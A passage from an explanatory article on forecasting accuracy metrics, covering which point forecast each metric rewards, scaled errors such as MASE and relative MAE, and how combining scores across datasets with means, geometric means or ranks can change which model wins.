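| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
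| Best number for each metric | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The pessimist narrowly beats the statistician on MAE and easily on MAPE, and the optimist wins when the error is divided by the forecast. The statistician's only mistake was to report the mean for every metric. The squares of normal random numbers are mostly small, with a few very large ones, so their median is only 0.455σ². Reporting the median lowers the MAE to 0.86, well below the pessimist's. For MAPE, the best forecast is as close to zero as possible, and the fourth forecaster reported 0.0000000001.

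Kolassa (2020) made the same argument in *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure*, a commentary on the M4 competition. A forecaster's beliefs about the future form a probability distribution, even if nobody writes it down. A point forecast summarises that distribution in one number, and the best summary depends on the metric.

### Why the mean minimises MSE

Write Y for the uncertain outcome, μ for its mean, f for the forecast and E for the average over all possible outcomes. The error Y − f is the sum of two parts, (Y − μ) and (μ − f). Squaring the sum gives

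(Y − f)² = (Y − μ)² + 2(Y − μ)(μ − f) + (μ − f)²

The middle term averages zero, because Y is as far above its mean as below it on average. That leaves

E(Y − f)² = E(Y − μ)² + (μ − f)²

The first term on the right is the variance of the outcome, which no forecast can change. The second is zero when f equals μ and positive otherwise, so the mean is the best forecast. RMSE and standardised MSE have the same best forecast, because taking a square root or dividing by a constant doesn't change which forecast has the lowest score.

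### Why the median minimises MAE and ND

Suppose a forecaster raises the forecast f by a tiny amount d. The absolute error falls by d for every outcome above f and rises by d for every outcome below it. Raising the forecast therefore reduces the expected error when more than half of the probability lies above f, and lowering the forecast reduces the error when more than half lies below. Neither change helps at the median, so the median is the best forecast under MAE. How far an outcome lies from the median makes no difference, so a rare huge order affects this forecast no more than an equally rare order slightly above the median.

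ND is MAE divided by a quantity that doesn't depend on the forecast, so the same forecast is best under both metrics on a given test set. This is also true of MASE, which *Error measures* points out is another rescaled MAE.

### A product that sells two days in five

The mean and median of a skewed distribution can be far apart. Suppose a shop sells none of a product on 60% of days and five units on the other 40%. Mean sales are 0.4 × 5 = 2 units a day, and the median is 0. The table shows the long-run scores of three constant forecasts.

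| Forecast | MSE | MAE | ND | SMAPE if 0/0 counts as 0 | SMAPE if 0/0 is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 6 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 15 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Of all possible forecasts, not only the three in the table, the best is 2 under MSE and 0 under MAE and ND. Under SMAPE, the best is 0 if a correct forecast of zero scores 0, and 5 if the evaluator leaves out days with such a forecast.

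Suppose the shop orders whatever the model forecasts and unsold units don't spoil. With a forecast of 2 a day, the shop orders 14 units a week, which matches average sales. With a forecast of 0, it orders nothing and sells nothing, so its records show only zeros and the forecast appears perfect.

Stocking zero is still cheapest if the product spoils overnight and an unsold unit costs as much as a missed sale, because a unit on the shelf goes to waste on 60% of days and sells on 40%. Once a missed sale costs more than 1.5 times as much as an unsold unit, the cheapest policy is to stock five. Stocking two is never cheapest for a single day, although two is the right average for planning a month's purchases.

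When more than half of the days have no sales, a forecast of zero has the lowest MAE, however large the sales on the other days. It also has the lowest SMAPE if a correct zero scores 0. Its SMAPE is then the share of days with sales, which is below one half, while any other forecast, as noted earlier, scores at least the share of days without sales. Kolassa lists this among SMAPE's shortcomings in the 2026 paper on the metric and calls the zero forecast "typically useless".

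*Error measures* gives three more examples, in which daily sales follow a Poisson distribution with means of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.6 units. The median is zero in all three, and it stays at zero for means up to about 0.69. The daily forecast that minimises MAE can therefore be zero for a product that sells 20 units a month.

The median is also a problem when forecasts have to add up. If sales on different days are independent, the median for a whole week in the example is 15 units, but the seven daily medians add up to 0. The weekly mean is 14, exactly seven times the daily mean. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022), a commentary on forecasting for products, shops and regions together, points out that squared error is the only common metric whose best forecasts add up in this way. A company that needs its shop forecasts to sum to its regional forecast should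 therefore forecast the mean and use MSE or RMSE.

### What dividing by the actual value does

Dividing errors by a number fixed before the forecast, such as the training error in MASE, removes scale without changing which forecast is best. Dividing each error by the actual value at that step does change the best forecast, because the divisor then depends on the outcome. Gneiting proves that when a metric multiplies each error by a weight that depends on the outcome, the best forecast is the one the unweighted metric would reward if each outcome's probability were multiplied by its weight.

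MAPE divides each absolute error by the actual value, so its best forecast is the median of a reweighted distribution that makes small outcomes more probable and large ones less. *Error measures* illustrates this with a die. The table adds the other metrics to that paper's MAPE figures.

| Forecast of one roll | MSE | MAE | MAPE | SMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.17 | 1.83 | 0.52 | 0.299 |
| 3 | 3.17 | 1.50 | 0.61 | 0.238 |
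| 3.5 | 2.92 | 1.50 | 0.71 | 0.235 |
| 4 | 3.17 | 1.50 | 0.81 | 0.231 |

For a roll of a fair die, the mean of 3.5 has the lowest MSE, and every forecast from 3 to 4 ties for the lowest MAE. MAPE weights each face by the inverse of its value, so faces 1 and 2 have 61% of the total weight, and the weighted median of 2 has the lowest MAPE. The chapter warns that a forecaster judged on MAPE could improve the score by cutting every forecast by, say, 10%. In three surveys of businesses and organisations that Gneiting summarises, 44% to 52% of respondents used MAPE.

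The same thing happens to ND if the evaluator computes it over very short windows and averages the results. For a window of one step, ND is the absolute percentage error, so the best forecast for a die roll is 2. When the evaluator pools thousands of rolls before dividing, any forecast from 3 to 4 is best. For windows of intermediate length, the best forecast falls between 2 and that range, because a window with low actual values has a small divisor and counts for more in the average.

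Some metrics remove scale at every step and still have the median or the mean as their best forecast, provided all values are positive. One is |ln(f/y)|, where f is the forecast and y is the actual value, and its best forecast is the median. Another is y/f − ln(y/f) − 1, which economists use for financial volatility under the name QLIKE, and its best forecast is the mean. Neither metric changes when f and y are multiplied by the same constant, but both are undefined when y is zero.

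### SMAPE and an outcome between 0 and 1

SMAPE has the forecast in its denominator as well, so its best forecast needs a separate calculation. Suppose the outcome is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The mean and the median are both 0.5. For a forecast f, the expected SMAPE is the sum of two areas, one for outcomes below f and one for outcomes above it:

- below f: ∫ (f − y)/(f + y) dy from 0 to f = 2f·ln 2 − f
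- above f: ∫ (y − f)/(y + f) dy from f to 1 = 1 − f − 2f·ln((1 + f)/(2f))

Adding them gives

expected SMAPE = 1 − 2f + 2f·ln(4f/(1 + f))

The slope of this curve is zero where ln(4f/(1 + f)) = f/(1 + f), at f ≈ 0.556. If SMAPE decides the ranking, a forecaster who knows the distribution exactly will therefore report a number 11% too high.

The cause is the metric's asymmetry, described earlier. Raising the forecast f by a tiny amount d changes the score for an outcome y by about 2yd/(y + f)². At a forecast of 0.5, the score for an outcome of 0.95 falls by 0.90d, while the score for an outcome of 0.05 rises by only 0.33d. SMAPE is already close to its maximum for outcomes near zero, so moving the forecast further from them raises the score only slightly.

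Forecasting 0.556 instead of 0.5 lowers expected SMAPE only from 0.2877 to 0.2852, less than 1%, and raises MAE by 1.3%. The gap between the SMAPE-best forecast and the median also shrinks quickly for series that stay away from zero. If the outcome is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 150, the SMAPE-best forecast is about 100.5, compared with a median of 100.

SMAPE can also favour forecasts below the mean. It gives the same score to forecasts of half and twice the actual value, so the best forecast is the median whenever the logarithm of the value has a symmetric, bell-shaped distribution. This is true of the lognormal distribution, a common model for prices and incomes, whose median is lower than its mean.

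### Training on one loss and testing on another

A model trained to minimise squared error (L2 loss) learns to forecast the mean, and one trained to minimise absolute error (L1 loss) learns to forecast the median. Two models trained with different losses can therefore learn the same things about a series and still get different scores.

In the shop example, an L1 model would forecast 0 and an L2 model would forecast 2. The L1 model's MAE is 17% lower and its MSE is 67% higher, although both models have the same information. Hewamalage and colleagues report seeing papers that compare methods by MAE after training the new method on L1 loss and all its competitors on L2. In such a paper, part of the new method's lead comes from the loss rather than its design.

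Some researchers doubt that matching the training loss to the metric matters much in practice. *Forecasting and loss functions*, a paper on the M-Competition, argued that such matching is impractical because people use the same forecast for many purposes, and found little evidence that it would change how methods compare. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* (2021) reported a large empirical study of how methods rank on average, and found only small discrepancies between error measures, especially between measures of the same type.

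*Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* gives an example in which the best forecast depends on the metric. It uses a gamma distribution, which has only positive values and a long right tail, with a mean of 2. The forecast that minimises expected MAE is 1.678, and the one that minimises expected MAPE is 0.693. The expected scores of these two forecasts and of the mean can be calculated from the distribution's formula.

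| Forecast | MSE | MAE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (best for MSE) | 2.00 | 1.08 | 1.27 |
| 1.678 (best for MAE) | 2.10 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.693 (best for MAPE) | 3.71 | 1.39 | 0.69 |

Forecasting the mean instead of the median raises MAE by only 3% here, even though the distribution is clearly skewed. For a symmetric distribution, it would not raise MAE at all. A 3% increase will not change the order of two methods when one has 20% lower errors, so a study of very different methods can easily find that the choice between MSE and MAE hardly matters. But new neural networks often beat their predecessors by less than 3%, and the training loss can then determine which one ranks first. The mean also does much worse on MAPE, where its error is 83% higher than the best forecast's, and for slow-selling products, where its MAE was 20% higher in the shop example.

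### Naming the target first

Gneiting concludes that whoever asks for a point forecast should either announce the metric beforehand or name the quantity to forecast, such as the mean, and then use a metric that matches it. Otherwise, two competent forecasters with the same beliefs can report different numbers, and one will score better for no good reason. Researchers comparing models can apply the same rule by training every model on a loss that matches the test metric. If a model produces a full probability distribution, they can instead use its mean for MSE and its median for MAE, ND and MASE. One trained model can then supply a different number for each purpose, which answers much of the complaint that matching is impractical.

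Several metrics can be used together when they share a target, as MAE, MASE and pooled ND do for forecasts of the median. When a competition uses metrics with different targets, Gneiting recommends letting participants submit a separate forecast for each. Many long-horizon papers instead score the same forecast by both MSE and MAE. If a model trained on squared error has a lower MSE but a higher MAE than another model, the higher MAE may show only that the data are skewed.

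*fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) cites Kolassa's 2020 commentary for the warning that conflicting metrics within one forecasting task make its objective ambiguous. Alongside MASE, the benchmark of 100 tasks scores probability forecasts with a quantile loss at nine levels from 10% to 90%, scaled in the same way. At the 50% level, this loss is the same scaled absolute error as in MASE, so a model's median is the right forecast to submit for both.

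## When is it better to divide by the error of a simple forecast?

Dividing by the error of a simple forecast is better when series differ in how hard they are to predict and the evaluator wants to measure forecasting skill. SMAPE and ND divide by the size of the values, which is a poor guide to difficulty. The simple forecast is usually the naive forecast, which repeats the last value, or the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the last season. The best-known metric of this kind, the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), takes its divisor from past data, so it can mislead when the history is very short, varies very little or is unlike the test period.

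### Two series of the same size

Suppose two kiosks each sell 100 newspapers a day on average. Over five days, the steady kiosk sells 100, 102, 100, 98 and 100 copies, and the erratic one sells 100, 140, 80, 60 and 120. A model forecasts 10 copies too many every day at both. Its ND is 0.10 at each kiosk, and its SMAPE is 0.048 at the steady one and 0.052 at the erratic one. A simple forecast that repeats the previous day's sales misses by 2 copies on average at the steady kiosk and by 45 at the erratic one. The model's error is five times that of this simple forecast at the steady kiosk but less than a quarter of it at the erratic one, although ND and SMAPE are almost the same for both.

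Some published models have had errors that looked small but were slightly larger than the usual movement of the series. *A new accuracy measure based on bounded relative error for time series* (Chen, Twycross and Garibaldi, 2017) mentions a stock-price model with an average error of 1.3%, when the price moved by about 1.2% on an average day. Another model, for stock indices, had an average error of 84, when the indices' average fluctuation was 83. Its developers presented it as better than earlier models.

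Some forecast error is unavoidable because the data contain randomness, as the International Institute of Forecasters' *How Good Is a "Good" Forecast?* explains. Forecasters can't observe this part directly, so they use the error of a simple forecast as a rough guide to it. This works well for the delivery orders discussed earlier, where the best possible forecast had an ND of 0.39 for one area and 0.04 for 100 areas together. Repeating the last half-hour's orders would miss by about 2.2 orders in one area and 22.6 across all 100. The best possible forecasts miss by 1.6 and 16, about 0.7 of the simple forecast's error in both cases.

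### Relative error, relative MAE, MASE and RMSSE

Evaluators can divide by a simple forecast's error at each time step, over the whole test period, or over the training data. Here bₜ is the simple forecast at step t, T is the number of training values, and m is the number of steps in a season (1 if there is no season).

- Relative error at step t = (yₜ − ŷₜ) / (yₜ − bₜ)
- Relative MAE = model's test MAE / simple forecast's test MAE
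- MASE = model's test MAE / [ (1/(T − m)) Σ |yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ| ]
- RMSSE = √( model's test MSE / [ (1/(T − m)) Σ (yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ)² ] )

In MASE and RMSSE (root mean squared scaled error), the sum runs over the training data from step m + 1 to step T.

Armstrong and Collopy proposed the absolute value of the relative error as an easier alternative to Theil's U2. In their example, the actual value is 115, the model forecasts 120 and the naive forecast is 105, so the relative error is 5/10, or 0.50. The score becomes very large when the naive forecast is almost exactly right. If the naive forecast had been 114.9, the score would have been 50, and if it had been 115, the score would have been infinite. Armstrong and Collopy therefore replaced values above 10 with 10 and values below 0.01 with 0.01. Chen and colleagues instead add the model's absolute error to the denominator, so the ratio cannot exceed 1.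 Their version gives 5/(5 + 10), or 0.33, in the example.

Relative MAE averages the errors before dividing, so one naive forecast that happens to be very accurate has little effect on the result. It needs several forecasts of the same series, because with only one it reduces to a relative error. MASE takes its divisor from the training data, so it works even for a single forecast.

Suppose an ice-cream shop has two years of quarterly sales, in thousands of dollars, and a model forecasts the third.

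| Quarter | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3, actual | Year 3, forecast | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 20 | 24 | 26 | 28 | 2 |
| Spring | 40 | 46 | 52 | 49 | 3 |
| Summer | 70 | 74 | 82 | 79 | 3 |
| Autumn | 30 | 32 | 36 | 36 | 0 |

The model's MAE is 8/4, or 2. The seasonal naive forecast for each quarter of year 2 is the sales in the same quarter of year 1. Its errors are 4, 6, 4 and 2, which average 4. MASE is 2/4, or 0.50, so the model's average error in year 3 was half that of the seasonal naive forecast in the training data. RMSSE is √(5.5/18), or 0.55.

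In year 3, the seasonal naive forecast would have missed by 2, 6, 8 and 4, an average of 5, so the relative MAE is 0.40. MASE and relative MAE differ because sales grew faster in year 3 than in year 2. A MASE below 1 therefore does not guarantee that the model beat the simple forecast on the test data.

Forecasting the median minimises MASE, as it does MAE, while forecasting the mean minimises RMSSE. For the product that sells nothing on 60% of days and five units on the rest, the naive forecast has an MAE of 2.4 and an MSE of 12. Always forecasting zero, the median, gives a MASE of 0.83 and an RMSSE of 0.91. Always forecasting 2, the mean, gives a MASE of 1.00 and an RMSSE of 0.71. Hewamalage and colleagues therefore recommend RMSSE over MASE for intermittent series when the days with sales matter, and the M5 forecasting competition used it.

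### Both tests at once

MASE passes the multiplication test because multiplying all the data by c multiplies both the model's errors and the differences between past values by c. It passes the addition test because a constant added to all the data cancels from both: (yₜ + a) − (yₜ₋ₘ + a) = yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ. The table shows this for the ice-cream shop. Adding 100 could represent a catering contract worth exactly $100,000 a quarter that began before year 1 and that the model forecasts perfectly.

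| Metric | Thousands of dollars | Dollars | 100 added to every value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 2 | 2,000 | 2 |
| SMAPE | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.007 |
| ND | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| MASE | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

MASE works for temperatures in Celsius, share returns that cross zero, and data with the average subtracted. The training data must be transformed in the same way as the test data, or the score is invalid.

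Standardised MAE also passes both tests, but a trend affects it much more than it affects MASE. In the earlier example of a series that rises from 0 to 100 with fluctuations of standard deviation 5, a model that predicts the line but not the fluctuations has a standardised MAE of 0.14. Without the rise, it would be 0.80. If the rise is spread over many steps, MASE is about 0.71 in both cases, because a slow trend hardly changes the difference between neighbouring values.

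That 0.71 also shows that a simple forecast's error is an imperfect measure of how hard a series is to predict. When a series is pure noise around a fixed level, always forecasting that level gives an error 29% lower than the naive forecast's, whereas on a random walk no forecast beats the naive one. A one-step-ahead MASE of 0.8 would therefore be poor on noise but implausibly good on a random walk.

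### Hyndman and Koehler's argument

Rob Hyndman and Anne Koehler introduced MASE in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, where they rejected every measure that the M-Competition and the M3 competition had used. They tested the measures then recommended for comparing methods across series on three real series:

- a series from the M3 competition, in which neighbouring values are sometimes equal
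- Walt Disney's monthly stock returns, which include zeros and negative values
- monthly sales of a lubricant in large containers, with zeros in some months

They forecast each series with the historical mean, the naive forecast, simple exponential smoothing (a weighted average that favours recent values) and Holt's method, which adds a trend. They scored the forecasts on both the data used for fitting and later data. Many of the results were infinite or undefined because percentage errors divide by the actual value, which was sometimes zero, and relative errors divide by the naive forecast's error, which was zero wherever two neighbouring values were equal. Of the measures in their tables, only MASE worked for all three series.

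Hyndman and Koehler point out that none of these series is unusual, so the examples are good evidence that the older measures fail on ordinary data. They are weaker evidence that MASE should be the general standard, as the paper proposed, because pooled ND would also have been finite on all three series, although it would have meant little for the Disney returns. A finite value can also be misleading, and most later criticism of MASE concerns such cases.

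### Testing whether two models are equally accurate

One model can score better than another by luck, so researchers often apply a test that Diebold and Mariano published in 1995. The test squares or otherwise converts each model's errors, takes the difference between the two models at each step, and divides the average difference by its estimated standard deviation. If the models are equally accurate, the result should follow a standard normal distribution, provided the differences have a finite mean and variance.

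Franses (2015), in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, argued that scaled errors meet this condition whenever absolute errors do, because a scaled error is an absolute error divided by a fixed number. Percentage errors, symmetric percentage errors and errors relative to the naive forecast have divisors that can come arbitrarily close to zero, which can make the variance infinite.

He checked this with a simulation. Two inputs contributed equally to a series, and each of two models knew only one of them, so neither model was better. He produced 1,000 forecasts from each model and repeated the experiment 10,000 times. The test results followed the standard normal distribution with squared, absolute and scaled errors, but were far from it with the other three kinds, so a researcher who used the usual critical values with those would draw wrong conclusions.

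The simulated series is centred on zero, the worst case for percentage errors, and Franses used the 1993 form of SMAPE, whose denominator can be zero. The form that takes the absolute values of the actual and the forecast separately cannot exceed 1, so its variance is finite. The argument also does not favour MASE over MAE or ND on a single series. Each metric divides both models' errors by a single number (1 for MAE), which cancels out of the test, so all three give the same result.

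### Long horizons and the choice of season

The divisor in the original MASE is the average error of a one-step forecast, but many models forecast dozens or hundreds of steps ahead, which is harder. On a random walk, even the best possible forecast has an expected MASE of about 2.2 over 10 steps and 6.6 over 96. Hewamalage and colleagues note that scores from datasets with different horizons are therefore not comparable, and that values far above 1 may be weak evidence about the model's quality.

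Hyndman and Koehler address this by computing the simple forecast's past errors over the same horizon as the model's. Hewamalage and colleagues accept this remedy but find it more complicated to program and harder to explain. An easier option is to report the simple forecast's own MASE beside the model's, since the ratio of the two on one series is the relative MAE. The mismatch in horizons mostly disappears with a seasonal naive divisor if the model's horizon is no longer than one season, because the seasonal naive forecast is also made a full season ahead.

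The choice of seasonal period can matter as much as the horizon. For the ice-cream shop, dividing by the error of the ordinary naive forecast, which repeats the previous quarter, would raise the divisor from 4 to 26.9 and lower MASE from 0.50 to 0.07. The forecasts would look much better only because repeating summer sales in autumn gives a very poor forecast.

Electricity prices have both a daily and a weekly pattern, so it is less obvious which one the simple forecast should repeat. The documentation page *rMAE*, from the Python toolbox epftoolbox, scores one set of neural-network forecasts for a single market. The relative MAE is 0.403 when the simple forecast repeats the price from a week earlier. It rises to 0.527 when the simple forecast repeats the previous day's price for Tuesday to Friday and the previous week's price for other days, because this mixed rule is more accurate.

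Changing the season length in the simple forecast rescales every model's score on a given series by the same factor, so it cannot change their order on that series. But it changes each series' weight in an average over several series, which can change which model has the lowest average. An evaluator can limit this problem by choosing, before seeing any test results, the simple forecast with the lowest error on the training data, and by naming it next to the score.

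### Histories that hardly change

MASE is undefined if the training data never change, because the simple forecast's error is then zero. Chen and colleagues call this case irrelevant, while Hewamalage and colleagues consider it rare but possible for short intermittent series. A history that changes only slightly is a more common danger, and it is easy to overlook because the score is still finite.

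Suppose a spare part sold one unit in 100 days. Sales changed twice, from 0 to 1 and back, so the naive forecast has an average error of 2/99, or 0.02. If a model then misses by one unit a day, its MASE is 49.5. If the model has a MASE of 0.80 on each of the shop's 99 other products, its average over all 100 is 1.29. The model appears worse than the naive forecast although it did better on 99 products.

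Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, found such extreme values in real sales data, mainly in short series. They warn that trimming the largest scores biases the average downward, because the distribution has a long tail on only one side. A longer history helps avoid extreme values. An evaluator can also report the median score across series, or list the series with tiny divisors separately.

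### When the test period is unlike the past

MASE relies on the typical change from one step to the next staying about the same. Suppose an hourly electricity price moves by €5 an hour on average in the training data and by €50 in the test data, after a fuel shortage. A model misses by €30 where the naive forecast would miss by €50. Its relative MAE is 0.6, but its MASE is 30/5, or 6. If the two periods were swapped, a model that misses by €3 would also have a relative MAE of 0.6, but its MASE would be 3/50, or 0.06. The two MASE scores differ by a factor of 100, although the model's error is 60% of the naive forecast's in both cases.

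For this reason, the epftoolbox documentation recommends relative MAE, which takes its divisor from the test period. It also notes that models trained on different amounts of history would have different MASE divisors, and that a combination of such models would have none. The evaluator can easily avoid both problems by computing one divisor from an agreed stretch of history and using it for every model, but this does not correct for a real change between the past and the test period.

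Relative MAE also has weak points. If a short test period contains almost no change, the divisor becomes tiny. If a series has a strong trend and the naive forecast stays at the last training value throughout a long test period, the naive errors become so large that almost any model looks good, as Hewamalage and colleagues show. Moving the forecast origin forward, or choosing a simple forecast that continues the trend, avoids this second problem.

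### Averaging the ratios

Davydenko and Fildes showed that MASE over many series is a weighted arithmetic mean of each series' MAE ratio, with weights equal to the number of forecasts. They object that this favours the simple forecast. Suppose a model halves the simple forecast's error on one series, a ratio of 0.5, and doubles it on another, a ratio of 2. The average is 1.25, so the simple forecast appears better. If the model is the benchmark instead, the average is again 1.25, so each method appears worse when the other is the benchmark.

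Their alternative, the average relative MAE (AvgRelMAE), is the geometric mean of the ratios: multiply them together and take the root. Here it is √(0.5 × 2), or 1, which is a tie. With unequal numbers of forecasts, each ratio gets a weight:

AvgRelMAE = exp[ Σ nᵢ ln(rᵢ) / Σ nᵢ ]

where rᵢ is the relative MAE on series i and nᵢ is the number of forecasts for it. The divisor comes from the same period as the model's errors, so a change since the training period does less damage. The geometric mean also softens extreme ratios. For the shop with 100 products, it would be 0.83 instead of 1.29.

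Davydenko and Fildes used the metrics to test whether experts at a European maker of household and personal care goods improved a statistical program's forecasts by adjusting them. The data covered 4,779 adjusted monthly forecasts for 412 products. For AvgRelMAE, the benchmark is the program's unadjusted forecasts, which score 1 by definition.

| Metric | Program's forecasts | After experts' adjustments |
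|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 47.9% | 56.9% |
| Errors divided by the average of the series | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| MASE | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| AvgRelMAE | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The experts' adjustments made the forecasts considerably worse as measured by MAPE, but cut the error by 10% as measured by AvgRelMAE. MASE also shows an improvement, but only of about 6%. For upward adjustments alone, MASE shows no change and AvgRelMAE shows a gain of 4%. After the researchers trimmed the extreme values, errors divided by the series average fell from 0.33 to 0.31, which reversed the result in the table.

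Whether the arithmetic mean is biased depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. If an error of a given size, in units of the naive error, is equally bad in every series, then relative errors of 0.5 and 2 should average to 1.25, which is worse than matching the naive forecast on both series. The geometric mean is right if halving the error on one series should make up for doubling it on another. But it gives a perfect overall score to any model with no error on one series, however bad its other forecasts are. Benchmarks that span many datasets face the same choice, which the next section covers.

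The geometric mean is also safer for ratios of averages than for ratios at single steps. Davydenko and Fildes (2016), in *Forecast Error Measures*, compare two methods with the same error variance. One has normally distributed errors, and the other has many small errors and a few huge ones. The two are equally good by MSE, but the geometric mean of the step-by-step ratios is 0.69 in favour of the method with the huge errors. Averaging the errors within each series before taking the ratio largely removes this distortion, which was negligible in their 2013 experiments once a series had more than four forecasts.

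### When ND or SMAPE is still the better choice

ND needs only the test data, so it suits products and places with no usable history. A product on sale for two months has no seasonal naive forecast for Christmas, and MASE with a yearly season needs more than a year of data. Relative MAE may still be possible with one past value, but one value is a weak basis for judging how hard the series is to forecast. SMAPE also needs no history, and is acceptable if the values are well above zero and the forecasts are not far off.

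Managers also understand "our forecasts were off by 6% of sales" at once. A MASE of 0.8 is harder to explain, because it compares errors in one period with the errors of an unused forecast in a different period. SMAPE is less suitable for explaining errors to managers, because its percentages are not shares of sales. An error divided by the average of the training data also reads like a percentage, but *Are you sure you're precise?* (R-bloggers, 2019) warns that it is reliable only while the level of the series is stable.

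Finally, pooled ND is better when total error matters more than forecast skill, as it does for the electricity supplier in the earlier example. Armstrong and Collopy point out that cutting an error from 40 units to 20 is the same relative improvement as cutting one from 10 to 5, although the first would save the supplier four times as much.

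## How are scores from many datasets combined, and can the choice change which model wins?

To rank models across many datasets, an evaluator scores each model on each dataset and then combines the scores into one number per model. The usual choices are the average score, the average ratio of the model's score to a simple forecast's score, and the average rank. The choice can change which model wins when the leaders are close, or when a model is very good on some datasets and poor on others. Choosing what to forecast, such as a company's total sales or its sales to each customer, can matter even more.

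### Why a plain average is not neutral

A scale-free metric removes the effect of a dataset's units but not of its difficulty, as the earlier examples of delivery orders and random walks showed. So in a plain average, the datasets with the highest typical scores count the most.

Suppose models J, K and L forecast five datasets. The table gives their MASE. The scores for river levels are high because that dataset has a much longer horizon.

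| Dataset | Seasonal naive | J | K | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread sales | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Road traffic | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Electricity use | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Solar power | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| River levels | 10.0 | 7.0 | 16.0 | 10.0 |

Four common ways of combining these scores produce three different winners. The ratios in the second and third rows are each model's MASE divided by the seasonal naive forecast's MASE on the same dataset.

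| Summary | J | K | L | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean of MASE | 2.12 | 3.75 | 2.64 | J |
| Arithmetic mean of the ratios | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.84 | L |
| Geometric mean of the ratios | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.84 | K |
| Average rank (1 is best) | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.4 | L |

J wins on the plain mean because its MASE on river levels is 3 lower than L's, which outweighs a MASE that is 0.1 higher on each of the other four datasets. Halving J's error on bread sales would lower its plain mean by 0.09, the same as cutting its error on river levels by 6%.

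Dividing by the seasonal naive forecast's score makes scores roughly comparable across datasets. L then has the best arithmetic mean, but the three models are almost tied. K clearly has the best geometric mean, because its very low error on solar power affects that mean much more than the arithmetic mean.

### Ratios and the geometric mean

The previous section showed that when two models' error ratios are 1/2 and 2, each looks 25% worse than the other under the arithmetic mean, while the geometric mean gives a tie. Fleming and Wallace argued for the geometric mean in 1986, in an article on summarising computer benchmarks called *How not to lie with statistics*. The reason it works is that a geometric mean of ratios is also a ratio of geometric means:

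geometric mean of (model's error / baseline's error) = geometric mean of the model's errors / geometric mean of the baseline's errors

The denominator of the right-hand fraction is the same for every model, so changing the baseline multiplies all the results by the same number and cannot change their order. The units of each dataset also cancel. In the earlier shop and gumball machine example, model X's errors were 1.11 and 0.11 times model Y's. The geometric mean of these ratios is 0.35, which favours X, whether the machine's takings are in dollars or yen. Squaring the scores doesn't change the order either, so geometric means rank models the same way by MSE as by RMSE, provided there is one score per dataset.

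The size of the result still depends on the baseline. In one set of results from fev-bench, the forecasting benchmark described below, the pretrained model Chronos-Bolt has errors 26.5% lower than the seasonal naive forecast. A naive forecast that repeats the last value has errors 16.7% higher than the seasonal one, so Chronos-Bolt's errors would be 37% lower than that weaker baseline's. *WHATIF-BENCH* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tests how models respond to planned changes, such as a new load on a power grid, and uses the last value as its baseline. The best model it tests, the language model Claude Opus 4.8, lowers the error by 72.5%, but this figure can't be compared with percentages from fev-bench because the baselines differ.

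The geometric mean also treats equal percentage improvements as equally valuable, however small the error already is. Cutting a ratio from 0.02 to 0.01 improves the result as much as cutting one from 1 to 0.5, even though the first change may make no practical difference and the second halves an error as large as the seasonal naive forecast's. This is why K wins in the example, where its error on solar power, a fifth of the baseline's, outweighs its error on river levels, which is 60% higher than the baseline's. A company that can use a different model for each dataset would choose K for solar power, but one that needs a single model for everything might prefer L, which is never worse than the baseline.

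### Average rank, win rate and Elo

Ranks avoid the problem of size by ignoring it. The evaluator orders the models on each dataset and averages each model's positions. The win rate expresses the same information as the chance that a model beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen dataset. With M models,

win rate = 1 − (average rank − 1) / (M − 1)

In the example, L's average rank of 1.4 among three models is a win rate of 80%. K has 50% and J has 20%.

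Some benchmarks also use Elo ratings, which come from chess and estimate each model's strength from its wins and losses against the others. Shchur and colleagues prove that Elo, win rate and average rank put models in the same order if every model runs on every dataset, so agreement among the three is not extra evidence. *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) reports Elo ratings, average ranks, the number of first places and the geometric mean of relative errors. Only the geometric mean reflects how large the differences are.

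Ranks limit the effect of one very bad score, which can do no more than put a model last on that dataset. But a lead of 0.1% counts as much as a lead of 50%, so ranks among nearly equal models are partly noise.

Ranks also depend on which other models are compared. Suppose model F beats model G on two datasets out of three, so F has a win rate of 67% and G has 33%. Two more models are then added, both worse than F and G on the first two datasets, and both worse than G but better than F on the third. F still beats every other model on two datasets and none on the third, so its win rate stays at 67%. G now beats two of its three rivals on the first two datasets and all three on the last, so its win rate rises to 78% and it overtakes F, although neither model's forecasts have changed.

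The fev-bench results show the same dependence on a smaller scale. Chronos-Bolt's win rate was 64.8% among 14 models and 61.3% among 21, but its average improvement on the seasonal naive forecast was 26.5% in both comparisons. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026), a mathematical study of leaderboards, points out that a developer can exploit this effect by training a model specially for one dataset, which can raise that model's win rate and lower a competitor's even though the competitor's errors stay the same.

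### How fev-bench scores models

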